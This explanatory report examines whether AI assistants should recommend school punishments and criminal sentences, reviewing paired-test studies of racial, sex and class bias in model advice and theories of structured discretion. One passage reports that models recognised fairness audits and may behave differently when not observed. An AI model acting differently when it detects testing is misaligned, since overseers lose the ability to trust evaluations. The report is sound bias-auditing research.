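# Should AI Assistants Recommend Punishments? Structured Discretion, Bias and Officials' Use of Machine Advice

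## Who decides a punishment and what an AI recommendation adds

School principals, probation officers and judges can now ask an AI assistant what to do with a child or an offender and get a fluent answer in seconds. An assistant is a product that lets people put questions in ordinary words to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer written requests. Whether an assistant should name a punishment is a new question, but much of the evidence on what its advice might do comes from earlier attempts to limit officials' choice over punishment. Legislatures, courts and school boards have spent decades trying to do this with written codes, sentencing guidelines and scoring checklists, largely because people who had done similar things were getting different penalties.

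An ordinary case might begin with a fifteen-year-old swearing at a teacher in front of the class. The teacher sends him out with a short written referral, and the principal types the facts into an AI assistant and asks what to do.

*Leveraging ChatGPT in K-12 School Discipline* (2025), a Duquesne University study, includes nearly this case. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5, a model long since replaced by newer ones, a vignette about a pupil who was disrespectful and cursed in class. For most versions of the pupil, it listed steps that were not sanctions: investigate, meet the pupil, bring in the parents, check school policy, offer counselling, write a behaviour plan that rewards good conduct, train the teachers, and consider restorative practices, which aim to repair harm instead of punishing it. When the vignette described a fight in the cafeteria, ChatGPT listed suspension first, for anything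 from a few days to several weeks. That is advice to punish, but the range is so wide that the principal must still make most of the decision.

### From the referral to the appeal

By the time the principal types her question, other people have already shaped the answer. The teacher chose to report the incident rather than let it pass, and someone chose what to call it. "Profanity", "disrespect", "defiance" and "threatening a teacher" can all describe the same incident, and a discipline code may attach a different penalty to each. The principal then has to find out what happened, choose a sanction and, if the parents object, defend her choice to the district. Courts go through similar stages under other names.

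| Stage | School | Juvenile court | Adult court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A teacher writes a referral | Police arrest the child, or a school or parent refers the case | Police make an arrest |
| Naming the offence | The principal picks a category from the discipline code | Intake staff or a prosecutor decide whether to file a petition, and for what | A prosecutor picks the charges and may trade some away in a plea bargain |
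| Finding of fact | The principal hears the pupil, the teacher and any witnesses | A judge holds an adjudication hearing | A judge or jury gives a verdict, or the defendant pleads guilty |
| Choice of sanction | The principal picks detention, suspension or something milder | The judge orders a "disposition", such as probation | The judge passes sentence |
| Review | District officials hear an appeal | A higher court hears an appeal | A higher court hears an appeal; a parole board may later decide on release |

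Courts also decide whether to hold the child or the defendant in custody before anyone has established the facts, a decision that schools mostly don't make.

An assistant can be used at any of these points, and often it is used early. *Turn Discipline Notes into a Report + Parent Email* (2025), an item in the newsletter AI School Leadership Minute, recommends that principals paste rough notes about an incident into ChatGPT and ask for a formal report and a message to the family. This doesn't produce a penalty, but a district official will read the report if the parents appeal, and it matters whether it says a student "swore" or "verbally abused a member of staff".

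### Information, prediction, recommendation, decision

The principal can ask an AI assistant for information, a prediction or a recommendation. She gets information if she asks what the code says about profanity or wants a summary of the boy's earlier referrals. If she asks how likely he is to do it again, she gets a prediction, which estimates what will happen but doesn't name an action. If she asks "What should I do?", she is asking for a recommendation, such as "suspend for three days". Software that automatically entered a detention after a third late arrival would be making a decision, because no official would come between its output and the child.

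Summaries, predictions and recommendations are distinct, but a single document can easily mix them. *Scripting Useful AI Prompts for Community Supervision Solutions* (Laughlin, 2025), a webinar for probation staff by a retired officer, suggests one prompt that summarises a year of case notes and another that predicts reoffending rates from a dataset. A further prompt asks for a draft of the pre-sentence report that a probation officer prepares for the judge, including the offender's criminal history, risk level and "recommendations for sentencing". Laughlin stresses that staff should review the output and stay in charge. Still, the judge receives a single report and may be unable to tell which parts an officer thought through and which the officer merely left in.

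Legally, the official who signs a punishment decides it, and the AI only recommends. That distinction is less clear in practice because of automation bias, people's tendency to give machine advice more weight than it deserves.

An AI assistant can also recommend alternatives to punishment. *How a School Uses AI to Address Student Behavior Problems* (Langreo, 2026) describes how staff at Holmen Middle School in Wisconsin use a version of Google's Gemini set up with the district's own playbook for teaching social and emotional skills. The associate principal, Ben Tashner, gave the example of an eighth-grader who keeps throwing food at lunch after eight talks and several lunch detentions. Tashner asks the assistant for next steps and ways to open a conversation. He might then talk with the pupil about how to get his classmates' attention without throwing food. Punishment has already failed in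 this example, so Tashner uses the assistant to find another approach. He worried that an assistant built so tightly around one playbook might start giving the same answers every time.

### Discretion, and what it means to structure it

The principal's freedom to choose is called discretion. The standard account is *Discretionary Justice*, first published in 1969 by the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis. For Davis, officials have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose among courses of action or inaction. The teacher who pretends not to have heard the swearing has therefore used discretion too.

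Davis wanted to eliminate unnecessary discretion and to confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means setting outer limits, mostly through rules. A code might say, for example, that no pupil can lose more than three days of school for bad language. Structuring it means governing how officials choose within those limits, by having them publish the factors they consider, follow their own earlier decisions and give reasons. Checking it means having someone else review the result, as when a district officer reviews every suspension. Structured discretion, in the sense relevant to assistants, draws mainly on confining and structuring. Stated factors, ranges and a duty to give reasons guide the official, who still makes the choice. The best-known example is the sentencing grid, which gives a judge a range of punishment for each combination of offence and criminal record.

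In 1961 the police chief of Madison, Wisconsin, gave the kind of public account of discretion that Davis wanted. The city had a 10 p.m. curfew for unaccompanied children under 17, and the chief said officers enforced it only when a child seemed to have no legitimate reason to be out. A local newspaper called this the road to anarchy. Remington, in *Discretionary Justice*, a 1969 review of Davis's book, thought the chief deserved praise, because officers would enforce the curfew selectively whatever the ordinance said, and now people could see the policy and argue with it. Remington wanted juvenile agencies to do the same at arrest, detention, referral, adjudication and disposition, and to tell the child which policy applied and why.

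The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970) identified a weakness in Davis's case in *Discretionary Justice*, another review of the book. Davis offered no before-and-after studies showing that confined, structured or checked decisions were any fairer. He said the aim was "the optimum degree for each power in each set of circumstances" but never explained how to find it. Reiss also suspected that rules create discretion as well as remove it, because a longer rulebook gives an official more rules to choose from. And Davis said almost nothing about professionals whose job is to judge individual cases. Reiss gave the example of teachers, suggesting that a blow from a police officer might do an adolescent less lasting harm than the bad judgement of a teacher the child faces every day.

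In *Prosecutorial discretion in international criminal justice*, C. J. Davis (2022), a different author from Kenneth Culp Davis, rejects the older view of discretion as the space that rules leave. If a rule reduces discretion because it pushes a decision in one direction, then anything else that pushes the decision also reduces discretion, whether or not a lawyer would count it. An AI assistant's recommendation fits this description fairly well. On the older view, it leaves a principal's discretion untouched because it doesn't change what she may lawfully do. Yet seeing "suspend for three days" on the screen may well sway her, and if the same assistant advises thousands of principals, it may sway them all the same way.

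### Disparity and bias

People who argue about fairness in punishment often use three words as if they were one. Suppose that over a year the principals in a district deal with 100 pupils from group A and 100 from group B for swearing at a teacher, and suspend some of them. (The numbers are invented.)

| | First incident | Repeat incident | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 of 40 suspended | 30 of 60 suspended | 36 of 100 |
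| Group B | 8 of 80 suspended | 8 of 20 suspended | 16 of 100 |

The gap between 36 and 16 is a disparity, a difference in outcomes whatever its cause. Part of it arises because more group A pupils had an earlier incident. Group B pupils had a 10 per cent chance of suspension for a first incident and a 40 per cent chance for a repeat. At those rates, group A would have had 28 suspensions, 4 for first incidents and 24 for repeats. The difference in records therefore accounts for 12 of the 20 points. The other 8 are an unwarranted disparity, a difference that remains between cases alike in every respect that should matter. This assumes that only a pupil's record should matter.

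Bias means that a factor that ought not to matter, such as race, systematically caused decisions to shift. The 8-point disparity does not prove that. It could arise because most group A pupils attend schools where the principal suspends everybody more readily, in which case it would be unwarranted even though no principal reacted to race. A paired test checks for bias directly by giving the same decision-maker the same file twice, with only the name changed. This is hard to do with principals, because they would notice, but easy with an AI assistant. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families and schools, has already done it with behaviour plans.

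The 12 points that the records seem to explain may also reflect bias. A record consists of earlier referrals, and if teachers wrote up group A pupils for things they let pass in group B, that bias now looks like a legitimate reason for a sanction. No single file would show it. Reiss made a similar point about discrimination by employers, which is often far easier to demonstrate across a whole group than in the treatment of one person.

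### How many officials already ask

AI use in schools is high. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, found that 85 per cent of teachers had used AI in class in the 2024-25 school year. In a 2026 poll of 11,500 educators around the world, 80 per cent had used generative AI (THE Journal, *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom*, 2026), but that figure includes the 22 per cent of respondents who had tried it only once or twice, and the poll was run by a marketplace for teaching materials. RAND, the research organisation, found that nearly 60 per cent of principals were using AI for their work as early as 2023-24.

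Surveys measure the use of AI for discipline poorly. Laird and her colleagues asked teachers about classroom uses ranging from grading to remote proctoring, but not about discipline. The closest use they counted was help with the formal support plans that American schools write for pupils with disabilities, which can cover behaviour. They found that 57 per cent of licensed special education teachers had used AI for these plans. In their national survey of principals, Campos and Singleton (2026) found that educators mainly use AI for lesson planning and administrative tasks, and that school policies and training have lagged behind. Those administrative tasks could easily include incident reports. A survey that asks only principals may also miss use by assistant principals, many of whom spend most of their time on discipline and instructional leadership (Wallace Foundation, 2026).

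Slightly more is known about the use of AI for behaviour plans. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, an August 2025 news report, describes writing intervention plans of various sorts as a relatively common use among teachers, but gives no figure. Software companies evidently expected demand, since MagicSchool, an assistant for teachers, had a tool for behaviour suggestions and Google Classroom had a shortcut for generating "behavior intervention strategies". Google switched the shortcut off for more testing after Chalkbeat asked about the Common Sense Media results. Teachers can also come across such features without looking for them, as 24 per cent of those surveyed by Laird and colleagues said AI had appeared in a tool they already used. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises against using AI to generate behaviour plans,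 because the plans draw on many sources over a long period and an assistant has only what the teacher types in.

There seems to be no survey of AI use among juvenile justice staff, only training material and scattered examples. In *Juvenile Court and the Potential Impact of AI*, a webinar for juvenile court workers, Bowling (2025) lists recommendations to judges on bail and sentencing among the possible uses, but adds that being able to do something is no reason to do it. Russell Webster, who writes about probation, describes limited use so far in the adult system of England and Wales, mostly for searching case notes and transcribing meetings, and a planned system that would produce risk assessments and sentence plans. The best data are on American federal judges. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that over 60 per cent had used generative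 AI in their judicial work and fewer than a quarter used it weekly or daily. But only 112 of the 502 judges in the sample replied, and the sample included bankruptcy judges, who do not sentence anyone.

Officials are using assistants close to punishment decisions, though nobody has counted how many, and the tools will usually answer whatever they are asked. Should an assistant recommend a sanction, or should it give only information or a prediction and leave the rest to the official? If it does recommend one, would the kind of structure Davis proposed for people, with fixed ranges, stated factors and written reasons, keep its bias in check? Or would the bias move to a stage the structure doesn't cover, such as when someone decides what to call the boy's remark?

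## What language models recommend when a child misbehaves

Only a few researchers have tested what language models advise about a misbehaving child, and most of the models they tested are now out of date. Educators who rated the advice generally thought it sensible. Whether the advice changes with the pupil's race is less clear. Some studies found harsher treatment of Black pupils, while others found more lenient treatment of minority pupils. The studies closest to real school discipline have the weakest designs.

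### How a paired test works

Most of this research uses some version of the paired test, a method from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts research in which employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names, although their résumés were otherwise identical.

Testing an AI assistant's advice on discipline in the same way takes six steps:

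1. Write a referral, such as the one for the boy who swore at his teacher, and leave a blank for the pupil's race or name.
2. Fill in the blank differently for each version and change nothing else.
3. Give the assistant each version in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.
4. Repeat every version many times.
5. Sort the answers into categories chosen in advance, such as "suspension" and "no suspension". The people who do the sorting shouldn't know which version produced which answer.
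6. Compare the groups and work out how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Someone who makes 40 comparisons should expect about two to pass the usual 5 per cent test even if race has no effect, so the threshold has to be stricter.

The repeats matter because a language model normally picks each word partly at random from a set of likely ones, so the same question can produce "detention" one time and "suspension" the next. With only one answer per version, researchers cannot separate the effect of race from this random variation.

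Researchers also have to decide how to signal race. A label such as "a Black male student" is clear, but a principal might never type it. A name is more realistic but less clear, since it may also suggest a family's income. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), a Stanford University study of AI feedback on school essays, tested both. Names changed the feedback less than labels did, and less consistently.

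### Steady advice on violence, shifting advice on defiance

The study closest to a principal's actual question is *Leveraging ChatGPT in K-12 School Discipline*, the Duquesne University study in which ChatGPT 3.5 advised on a pupil who cursed in class. The study used ten vignettes, and the others included bullying, spitting on a teacher, refusing to stand for the national anthem and a locker that smelled of drugs. Each vignette had five versions, describing the pupil as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian-American or Native American. The author, Joseph Kush, entered the versions one at a time over three months and varied the order of the labels.

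Two professors of educational administration and two high school teachers then rated the advice from 1 to 5 on whether it was clear, suited the child's stage of development and fitted federal guidance on school discipline. Average ratings ran from 4.2 for the drugs case to 4.8 for the anthem case, in which ChatGPT advised respecting the student's rights and giving no punishment. This is decent evidence that even an old model could produce advice that experienced educators found acceptable. It would be stronger if the raters had also scored advice written by real principals, without knowing which was which.

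Advice can be rated highly and still differ by the pupil's race. Kush reports that ChatGPT's advice was most consistent for dangerous, violent or possibly criminal conduct and varied more for defiance and disrespect, offences for which teachers' own referrals show racial gaps. For "frequent defiance", ChatGPT suggested cultural sensitivity for every minority pupil but a referral to outside support only for the White pupil. For "disrespect", it told the principal to enforce consequences for the White and Black pupils but not the other three, and it suggested trying restorative measures before suspension for everyone except the White pupil.

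These differences vary in direction. The White pupil got extra support in one case and a tougher answer in another. The paper's text also conflicts with its summary table. In the text, the advice on drugs is the same for all five pupils, but in the table the White pupil gets slightly more leniency. For disrespect, the text describes several differences, but the table lists no notable ones.

Chance could account for much of this. In the cafeteria fight, ChatGPT's first suggestion was "suspension" for the White pupil and "immediate suspension" for the other four, and the text that followed was identical. Suppose ChatGPT wrote "immediate" in 80 per cent of its answers to this vignette, whatever the pupil's race. In a set of five answers, exactly one would lack the word 41 per cent of the time, and the White pupil's would be the only one without it 8 per cent of the time. With ten vignettes and,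 say, eight suggestions in each answer, there were about 80 places where such a difference could appear. If the wording of every suggestion varied this much, the White pupil's answer would be the only one without the harsher wording in about six or seven of them by chance.

The 80 per cent is a guess. The real figure is unknown because Kush reports only one answer for each version. Twenty repeats of the fight vignette would have done much to settle the question. Without repeats, the study can't show that race caused the difference between "suspension" and "immediate suspension".

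It is also unclear why ChatGPT's advice varied more for defiance and disrespect. The reason may be that both are matters of opinion, or that their vignettes are very short and gave ChatGPT less information. In the disrespect vignette, a junior-high teacher has referred a male student who is frequently disrespectful, and there are no other details. The fight vignette includes the boy's age, grade and family background, and the fact that he punched another student in the nose.

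### Suspension or detention for an invented offence

Castleman and Korolova (2025) ran many more trials in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*. They tested language models for adultification bias, the tendency to see Black girls as older, more defiant and more to blame than White girls of the same age. They gave each model the names of two students, such as Erin and Latasha, and said that both were acting out. The model had to invent a profile for each girl, covering her age, behaviour, attitude, grades and personal problems, and then assign "suspension" or "detention". They used 240 prompts for each type of scenario and shuffled the order of names and penalties.

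This roundabout method had a purpose. Models often refuse to say whether a Black girl or a White girl deserves the harsher penalty, but they will answer once the question is about two profiles. Castleman and Korolova measured bias as a difference between two shares:

bias(Black, White) = S_B / (S_B + D_B) − S_W / (S_W + D_W)

S_B and D_B are the numbers of suspensions and detentions that the model gave to girls with Black names, and S_W and D_W are the same counts for girls with White names. A score of 0 means equal treatment, and 1 means that the model suspended every Black girl and no White girl. The researchers also compared Asian and Latina names with White ones. In another scenario, the model decided which of two girls had committed a misdemeanour and which had been wrongly accused.

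| Model | Suspension, Black v. White | Suspension, Latina v. White | Suspension, Asian v. White | Guilt, Black v. White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

If GPT-4o suspended exactly one girl in each pair, a difference of 0.16 would mean suspending the Black girl in 58 of every 100 pairs and the White girl in 42 (0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16). Equal treatment would give 50 each, so the model would treat the Black girl worse more often, but far from always.

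The scores of 0.16 and 0.14 were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, the threshold the researchers used. Llama 8B's 0.09 was significant only at the 5 per cent level, and GPT-3.5's 0.04 was significant at neither. Within each family the larger model was more biased, so these results give no sign that a more capable model would be fairer.

None of the guilt scores in the table differed reliably from zero. The paper's introduction says models more often presumed Black girls guilty, but its results don't support this. Castleman and Korolova suspect that developers have worked harder to remove bias from criminal matters than from school ones.

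The main difficulty is that the two girls in a pair haven't done the same thing. In the published example, Llama 70B described Erin as a sixteen-year-old who talks back to teachers, and gave her a week's detention and a meeting with the school counsellor. It described Latasha as a seventeen-year-old who had been in a fight that damaged property, and gave her a three-day suspension. Most principals would punish the fight more heavily, whoever was in it. The bias seems to lie in the story the model generated about Latasha, and the experiment can't show whether the model would also give her a harsher punishment for the same act.

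An assistant has much more room to invent details when a principal types "Latasha has been acting out again, what should I do?" than when the principal types in a full referral. It could also add similar details when turning rough notes into a formal report, and the bias would then enter before anyone had discussed a penalty. Castleman and Korolova didn't test either situation, and principals seldom ask about two pupils at once.

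Their other experiment suggests that asking a model directly about its attitudes is a poor way to check it for bias. When asked to rate how defiant, mature or innocent girls of each race are, GPT-4o scored Black girls lower than White girls on the traits linked to adultification. But in the task with invented profiles, the same model suspended Black girls more often.

### What a teacher can't see in one plan

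Common Sense Media tested the behaviour tools in two products that teachers use, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini. According to Chalkbeat, the researchers took one prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, and ran it 50 times with White-coded names and 50 times with Black-coded names, half of them male and half female. They concluded that the tools produced more punitive plans for students with Black-coded names.

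The published examples are less clear-cut than that. For Annie, Gemini stressed "consistent non-escalating responses" and positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression, along with positive reinforcement for good behaviour. For Kareem, it suggested only defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviours. Lakeesha's plan sounds a little sterner than Annie's, while Kareem's differs mainly in offering less. None of the quoted passages recommends suspension. Common Sense Media's summary of its assessment doesn't give how many plans in each group fitted the pattern, so readers can't tell from it how large the gap was.

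Robbie Torney, who directs the organisation's AI programmes, told Prothero that the plans for Black-coded names had looked "pretty good" to him when he read them one at a time (*Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*, 2025). He noticed the differences only when he compared the two groups of plans as a whole.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an assistant writes a stern plan for 40 per cent of pupils with Black-coded names and 20 per cent of pupils with White-coded names. Kareem's teacher sees only one plan. It is probably mild, which gives her no reason to think about bias. Even a stern plan would prove little, because one in five pupils with White-coded names gets one too.

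Suppose the teacher is suspicious and runs the prompt again with a White-coded name. There is a 32 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.8) that Kareem's plan is stern and the other mild, and a 12 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.6) of the reverse, which would lead her to conclude that the assistant favours Kareem. In the remaining 56 per cent of cases she sees no difference. With 50 plans for each group, she would expect about 20 stern ones against 10, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a hundred.

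Google withdrew its shortcut, but both it and MagicSchool said they couldn't reproduce the result. In the statements quoted by the press, neither company said how many plans it generated or how it judged them. A failed repeat isn't strong evidence against the original finding, because even if the true rates were 40 and 20 per cent, a second test of the same size would miss the gap roughly four times in ten.

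The products may also have changed between the two tests. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how quickly fairness tests go out of date, notes that outputs alone don't show whether a provider has changed how it runs a model or replaced the model. Common Sense Media's result is best treated as a warning, and someone should follow it up with published counts.

MagicSchool also told Chalkbeat that it instructs users to leave out pupils' names. If teachers follow that instruction, it would remove the cue this test relied on.

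### Softer treatment of minority pupils

Language models don't always treat minority pupils more harshly. In Tan and colleagues' study, four models gave feedback on 600 essays by eighth-graders, with and without a description of the writer. When the prompt described the writer as Black, the feedback contained more words of praise, such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful", and fewer words associated with criticism, such as "unclear", "evidence" and "avoid". When it described the writer as White, the same essays got more advice about evidence and the structure of the argument.

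This is a compensating bias, a shift in favour of a group that people have often treated worse. It is still bias, because race changed the response to identical work, and the extra kindness may do harm. Teachers do something similar when they soften criticism of minority pupils for fear of seeming unfair. In The Hechinger Report, Tanya Baker, who runs the National Writing Project, worries that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn". In discipline, the equivalent might be a principal who lets a Black pupil off lightly and never arranges the help that a White pupil would get. Kush's defiance vignette, where only the White pupil was referred to outside support, looks a bit like this, although the evidence is a single answer.

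*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that comes closer to suspension decisions than feedback on essays does. It collected 243,000 answers from six models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini Flash 3.5. Each model played an experienced school counsellor and chose one of four answers about a pupil. The researchers compared 14 descriptions, such as "African American male" or "low-income", with plain "a student". They also varied how much information the model received, from almost nothing to grades, attendance and disciplinary record.

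When the description was negative but vague, for example calling the pupil inconsistent and sometimes disengaged, the models tended to defend pupils who had a label. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated African American boys 0.56 points higher than the unlabelled student for gifted programmes, and African American girls 0.50 points higher in planning for life after graduation. Some of this may be compensation for racism, but the ratings rose for every racial group, including White pupils, so part of the effect may come from having any label at all.

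Class had a more familiar effect. When the models had almost no other information, they rated low-income students 0.59 points below the unlabelled student in graduation planning and affluent students 0.39 points above. A school that checked its assistant only for racial bias would miss this difference.

Vague descriptions produced an average shift of 0.19 points in either direction, compared with 0.07 for descriptions with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. This fits the other studies reasonably well, since Kush's vignettes about defiance and disrespect contained hardly any facts and Castleman and Korolova's model had to generate all of its own. DeepSeek Reasoner stayed about as biased when given average grades and attendance, so concrete facts may not reduce bias in every model. Still, a referral that records what the boy said, to whom and after what warning probably leaves less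 room for bias than one that only describes him as "defiant".

One of the ten situations in the counselling study was a discipline referral, and the models were asked how severe the response should be. The paper's text gives no separate result for that question. The models could choose nothing harsher than a formal warning, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether any of them would recommend suspending one pupil but not another.

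### Tests of newer models

GPT-5.2 was the least biased model in the counselling study. For 13 of the 14 groups, its answers didn't differ significantly from those it gave about an unlabelled student. But Grok 4.1 Fast, another recent model in the study, favoured affluent pupils over poor ones more than any other model did. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on choosing between students in which the size and even the direction of bias changed from one version of a model to the next. Results for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence of how a school's assistant behaves today.

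The best recent paired test comes from outside schools. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 preplanned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference by race or sex after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models' shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance.

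That is encouraging, and it is much stronger evidence than any available for school discipline. But when the models ranked candidates side by side, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic trait in the study. Anyone who asks an assistant which of two pupils deserves the harsher penalty should therefore ask again with the pupils in the opposite order.

The models also recognised some of the tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them one file under four different names and asked an open-ended question about the purpose of the request, their answers described it as a check for fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. They also ranked the four files equally every time, but they did so too when the files differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal treatment in such an obvious test can't show how a model behaves when nobody seems to be checking.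 In other trials, the researchers hid the comparison better by mixing files of different quality, and again found no significant racial difference.

Nobody seems to have published a paired test in which a model released in 2026 chooses between suspension and a milder response for the same misconduct. Sparks (2026) noted in June, in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, that the Stanford essay study had left out the newest models, and companies have released newer ones since. Meanwhile, AI tools continue to produce disciplinary paperwork. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* of Gemini K–12, Google's assistant for schools, reported that the assistant would draft final warnings and notices removing a student from school without the background needed to get them right.

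A good test of bias in disciplinary advice would also have to vary dialect, not only names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which models made racially biased decisions based on dialect alone. A referral for swearing often quotes the pupil, so an assistant might infer his race from the quote even after the principal has deleted his name.

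## How language models perform when asked to set sentences

Advice on sentencing is easier to test than advice on school discipline because a prison term is a number that researchers can compare with the one a real judge chose. In some studies, language models were more consistent than judges and chose similar sentences, but in the largest study they were biased and their sentences were off by years. These results seem contradictory partly because the studies measured different things.

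### Consistency, accuracy and bias

A system is consistent if it gives the same answer every time it gets the same case. It is accurate if its answers are close to a benchmark, such as the sentences real judges passed. It is unbiased if its answers don't change with something that shouldn't matter, such as the defendant's sex.

Suppose a man and a woman with identical records commit identical burglaries, and the benchmark is 12 months for each. Three systems sentence each of them twice. (The numbers are invented.)

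| System | Man (months) | Woman (months) | Same answer each time? | Average error | Average gap between man and woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14 | 10, 10 | Yes | 2 months | 4 months |
| B | 9, 15 | 15, 9 | No | 3 months | None |
| C | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | Yes | 8 months | None |

System A is perfectly consistent and the most accurate of the three, but it is the only one biased by sex. A court could run the man's file through it a hundred times and not notice the bias, because the result would be 14 months every time. System B favours neither sex, but its sentences depend on chance. System C treats everybody alike, but its sentences are far too harsh.

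Real models can behave like System A. *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments* (Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka, 2025) tested two models that are now old, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, on shoplifting cases under a Polish law that allows three months to five years in prison. The models ran at temperature zero, which minimizes chance in their choice of words, so the same prompt should nearly always produce the same prison sentence. Their sentences still varied with the defendant's sex and number of children, and women with children stood out most. Similarly, in NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, models acting as jurors in sexual assault cases varied less than human jurors but showed the same psychological biases.

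### What JudiFair found in Chinese cases

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced JudiFair, the dataset for the largest test so far. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and listed 65 details that shouldn't affect a sentence. Some concerned the defendant or the victim, such as sex, religion or wealth, and others the proceedings, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The details had 161 possible values in total, and writing each value into each judgment produced 177,100 versions of the facts. The researchers excluded cases in which a detail might matter legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

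Each of the 16 models was told to act as a judge who knew Chinese law well and to give a sentence in months without explaining it. Fifteen of the models were run at temperature zero.

On average, the sentence changed in over 15 per cent of judgments when one irrelevant detail changed. Hu and colleagues call this inconsistency, but they use the term slightly differently from the table above, where consistency concerns identical files. Some of the changes may have been random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero.

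The researchers tested for bias by checking whether the changes tended to go in one direction. They made 96 comparisons for each model, and 14 of the 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain. The defendant's wealth affected sentences in 10 of the 13 models for which they report it, and the victim's age in only one. Women generally got shorter sentences in models where sex mattered, and defendants from another province tended to get longer ones where household registration mattered. Earlier research had found similar patterns among human judges.

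A statistically significant bias can still be tiny. Hu and colleagues also tested whether the irrelevant details changed the size of a model's errors, and the significant effects included some of less than a day and one of almost 18 months. We can therefore infer little about how much extra time a typical defendant would serve from the finding that 14 of 15 models were biased.

On average, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months, or 219 per cent of the real sentence. Many must have been far too long, because even a sentence of zero would be wrong by only 100 per cent. An error of 219 per cent is roughly equivalent to giving 38 months where the judge gave 12. The instructions may have contributed to these errors. They told the models to assume that surrender, remorse and similar factors were absent unless the case mentioned them, and they included no comparable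 cases to show what Chinese courts usually impose.

### Why a more accurate model can be more biased

In JudiFair, the models with the smallest errors had the largest number of significant biases. Error was measured against the sentences judges had actually given, so a model could reduce its error by copying the judges' biases. Suppose judges gave men 14 months and women 10 for the same burglary. A model that answers 12 for everybody is wrong by two months every time, while one that has picked up the difference answers 14 and 10 and has no error. Training a model on past sentences, or buying the one that predicts them best, therefore rewards copying whatever bias those sentences contain.

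Chinese judgments can't be the source of all the models' biases, because the models also reacted to details those judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation. The link with accuracy may also be partly an effect of measurement. A small bias is hard to detect if a model's sentences vary randomly. Hu and colleagues found fewer significant biases in the more inconsistent models, and fewer still when they raised the temperature. The accurate models may have been more consistent, which would make their biases easier to see. Fifteen models are too few to separate these explanations.

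All 16 models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized. Newer models in the sample were no fairer than older ones, but a one-year range is weak evidence about models released in late 2026.

### Are models closer to the right sentence than judges are?

Two studies from the University of Haifa in Israel are much more favourable. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026) gave GPT, Gemini and Claude two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and compared their sentences with those of 123 retired judges. They used a bare request, a request with examples, and a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The researchers conclude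 that well-prompted models may sentence more accurately than people.

The lower variation matters because differences between judges are one source of unwarranted disparity. But closeness to the judges' average is a weak test of accuracy. If five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime, their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that prints "7 years" for every case is only one year away, so it scores better than the judges without using any facts of the case.

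A model can be closer than judges to the average sentence and still be further from the correct one. If the right sentence in the invented case were 4 years, the judges would be off by 2.8 years on average and the program by 3. Perry and colleagues accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they treat the average as a minimal standard and mistakenly argue that a model that does better on it must be closer to any plausible correct answer.

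Averaging judges' sentences largely cancels out the differences between harsh and lenient judges, but it keeps any bias they share. If nearly all of them add a year for a foreign defendant, the average includes that year, and a model that matches the average exactly will repeat the bias. Two fictional cases are also very few, and a model could do well on both but still set the wrong sentences for burglary or fraud.

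The other Haifa study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), used real cases. The models' predicted sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had passed and were about as severe. The predictions were also consistent across repeated runs and between different models. These results are far better than the 65-month error in JudiFair, which suggests that JudiFair's error isn't a general limit on what models can do. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the two studies used different cases, models and prompts. The benchmark was again judges' own decisions, so models that had learned the judges' biases could also match it closely.

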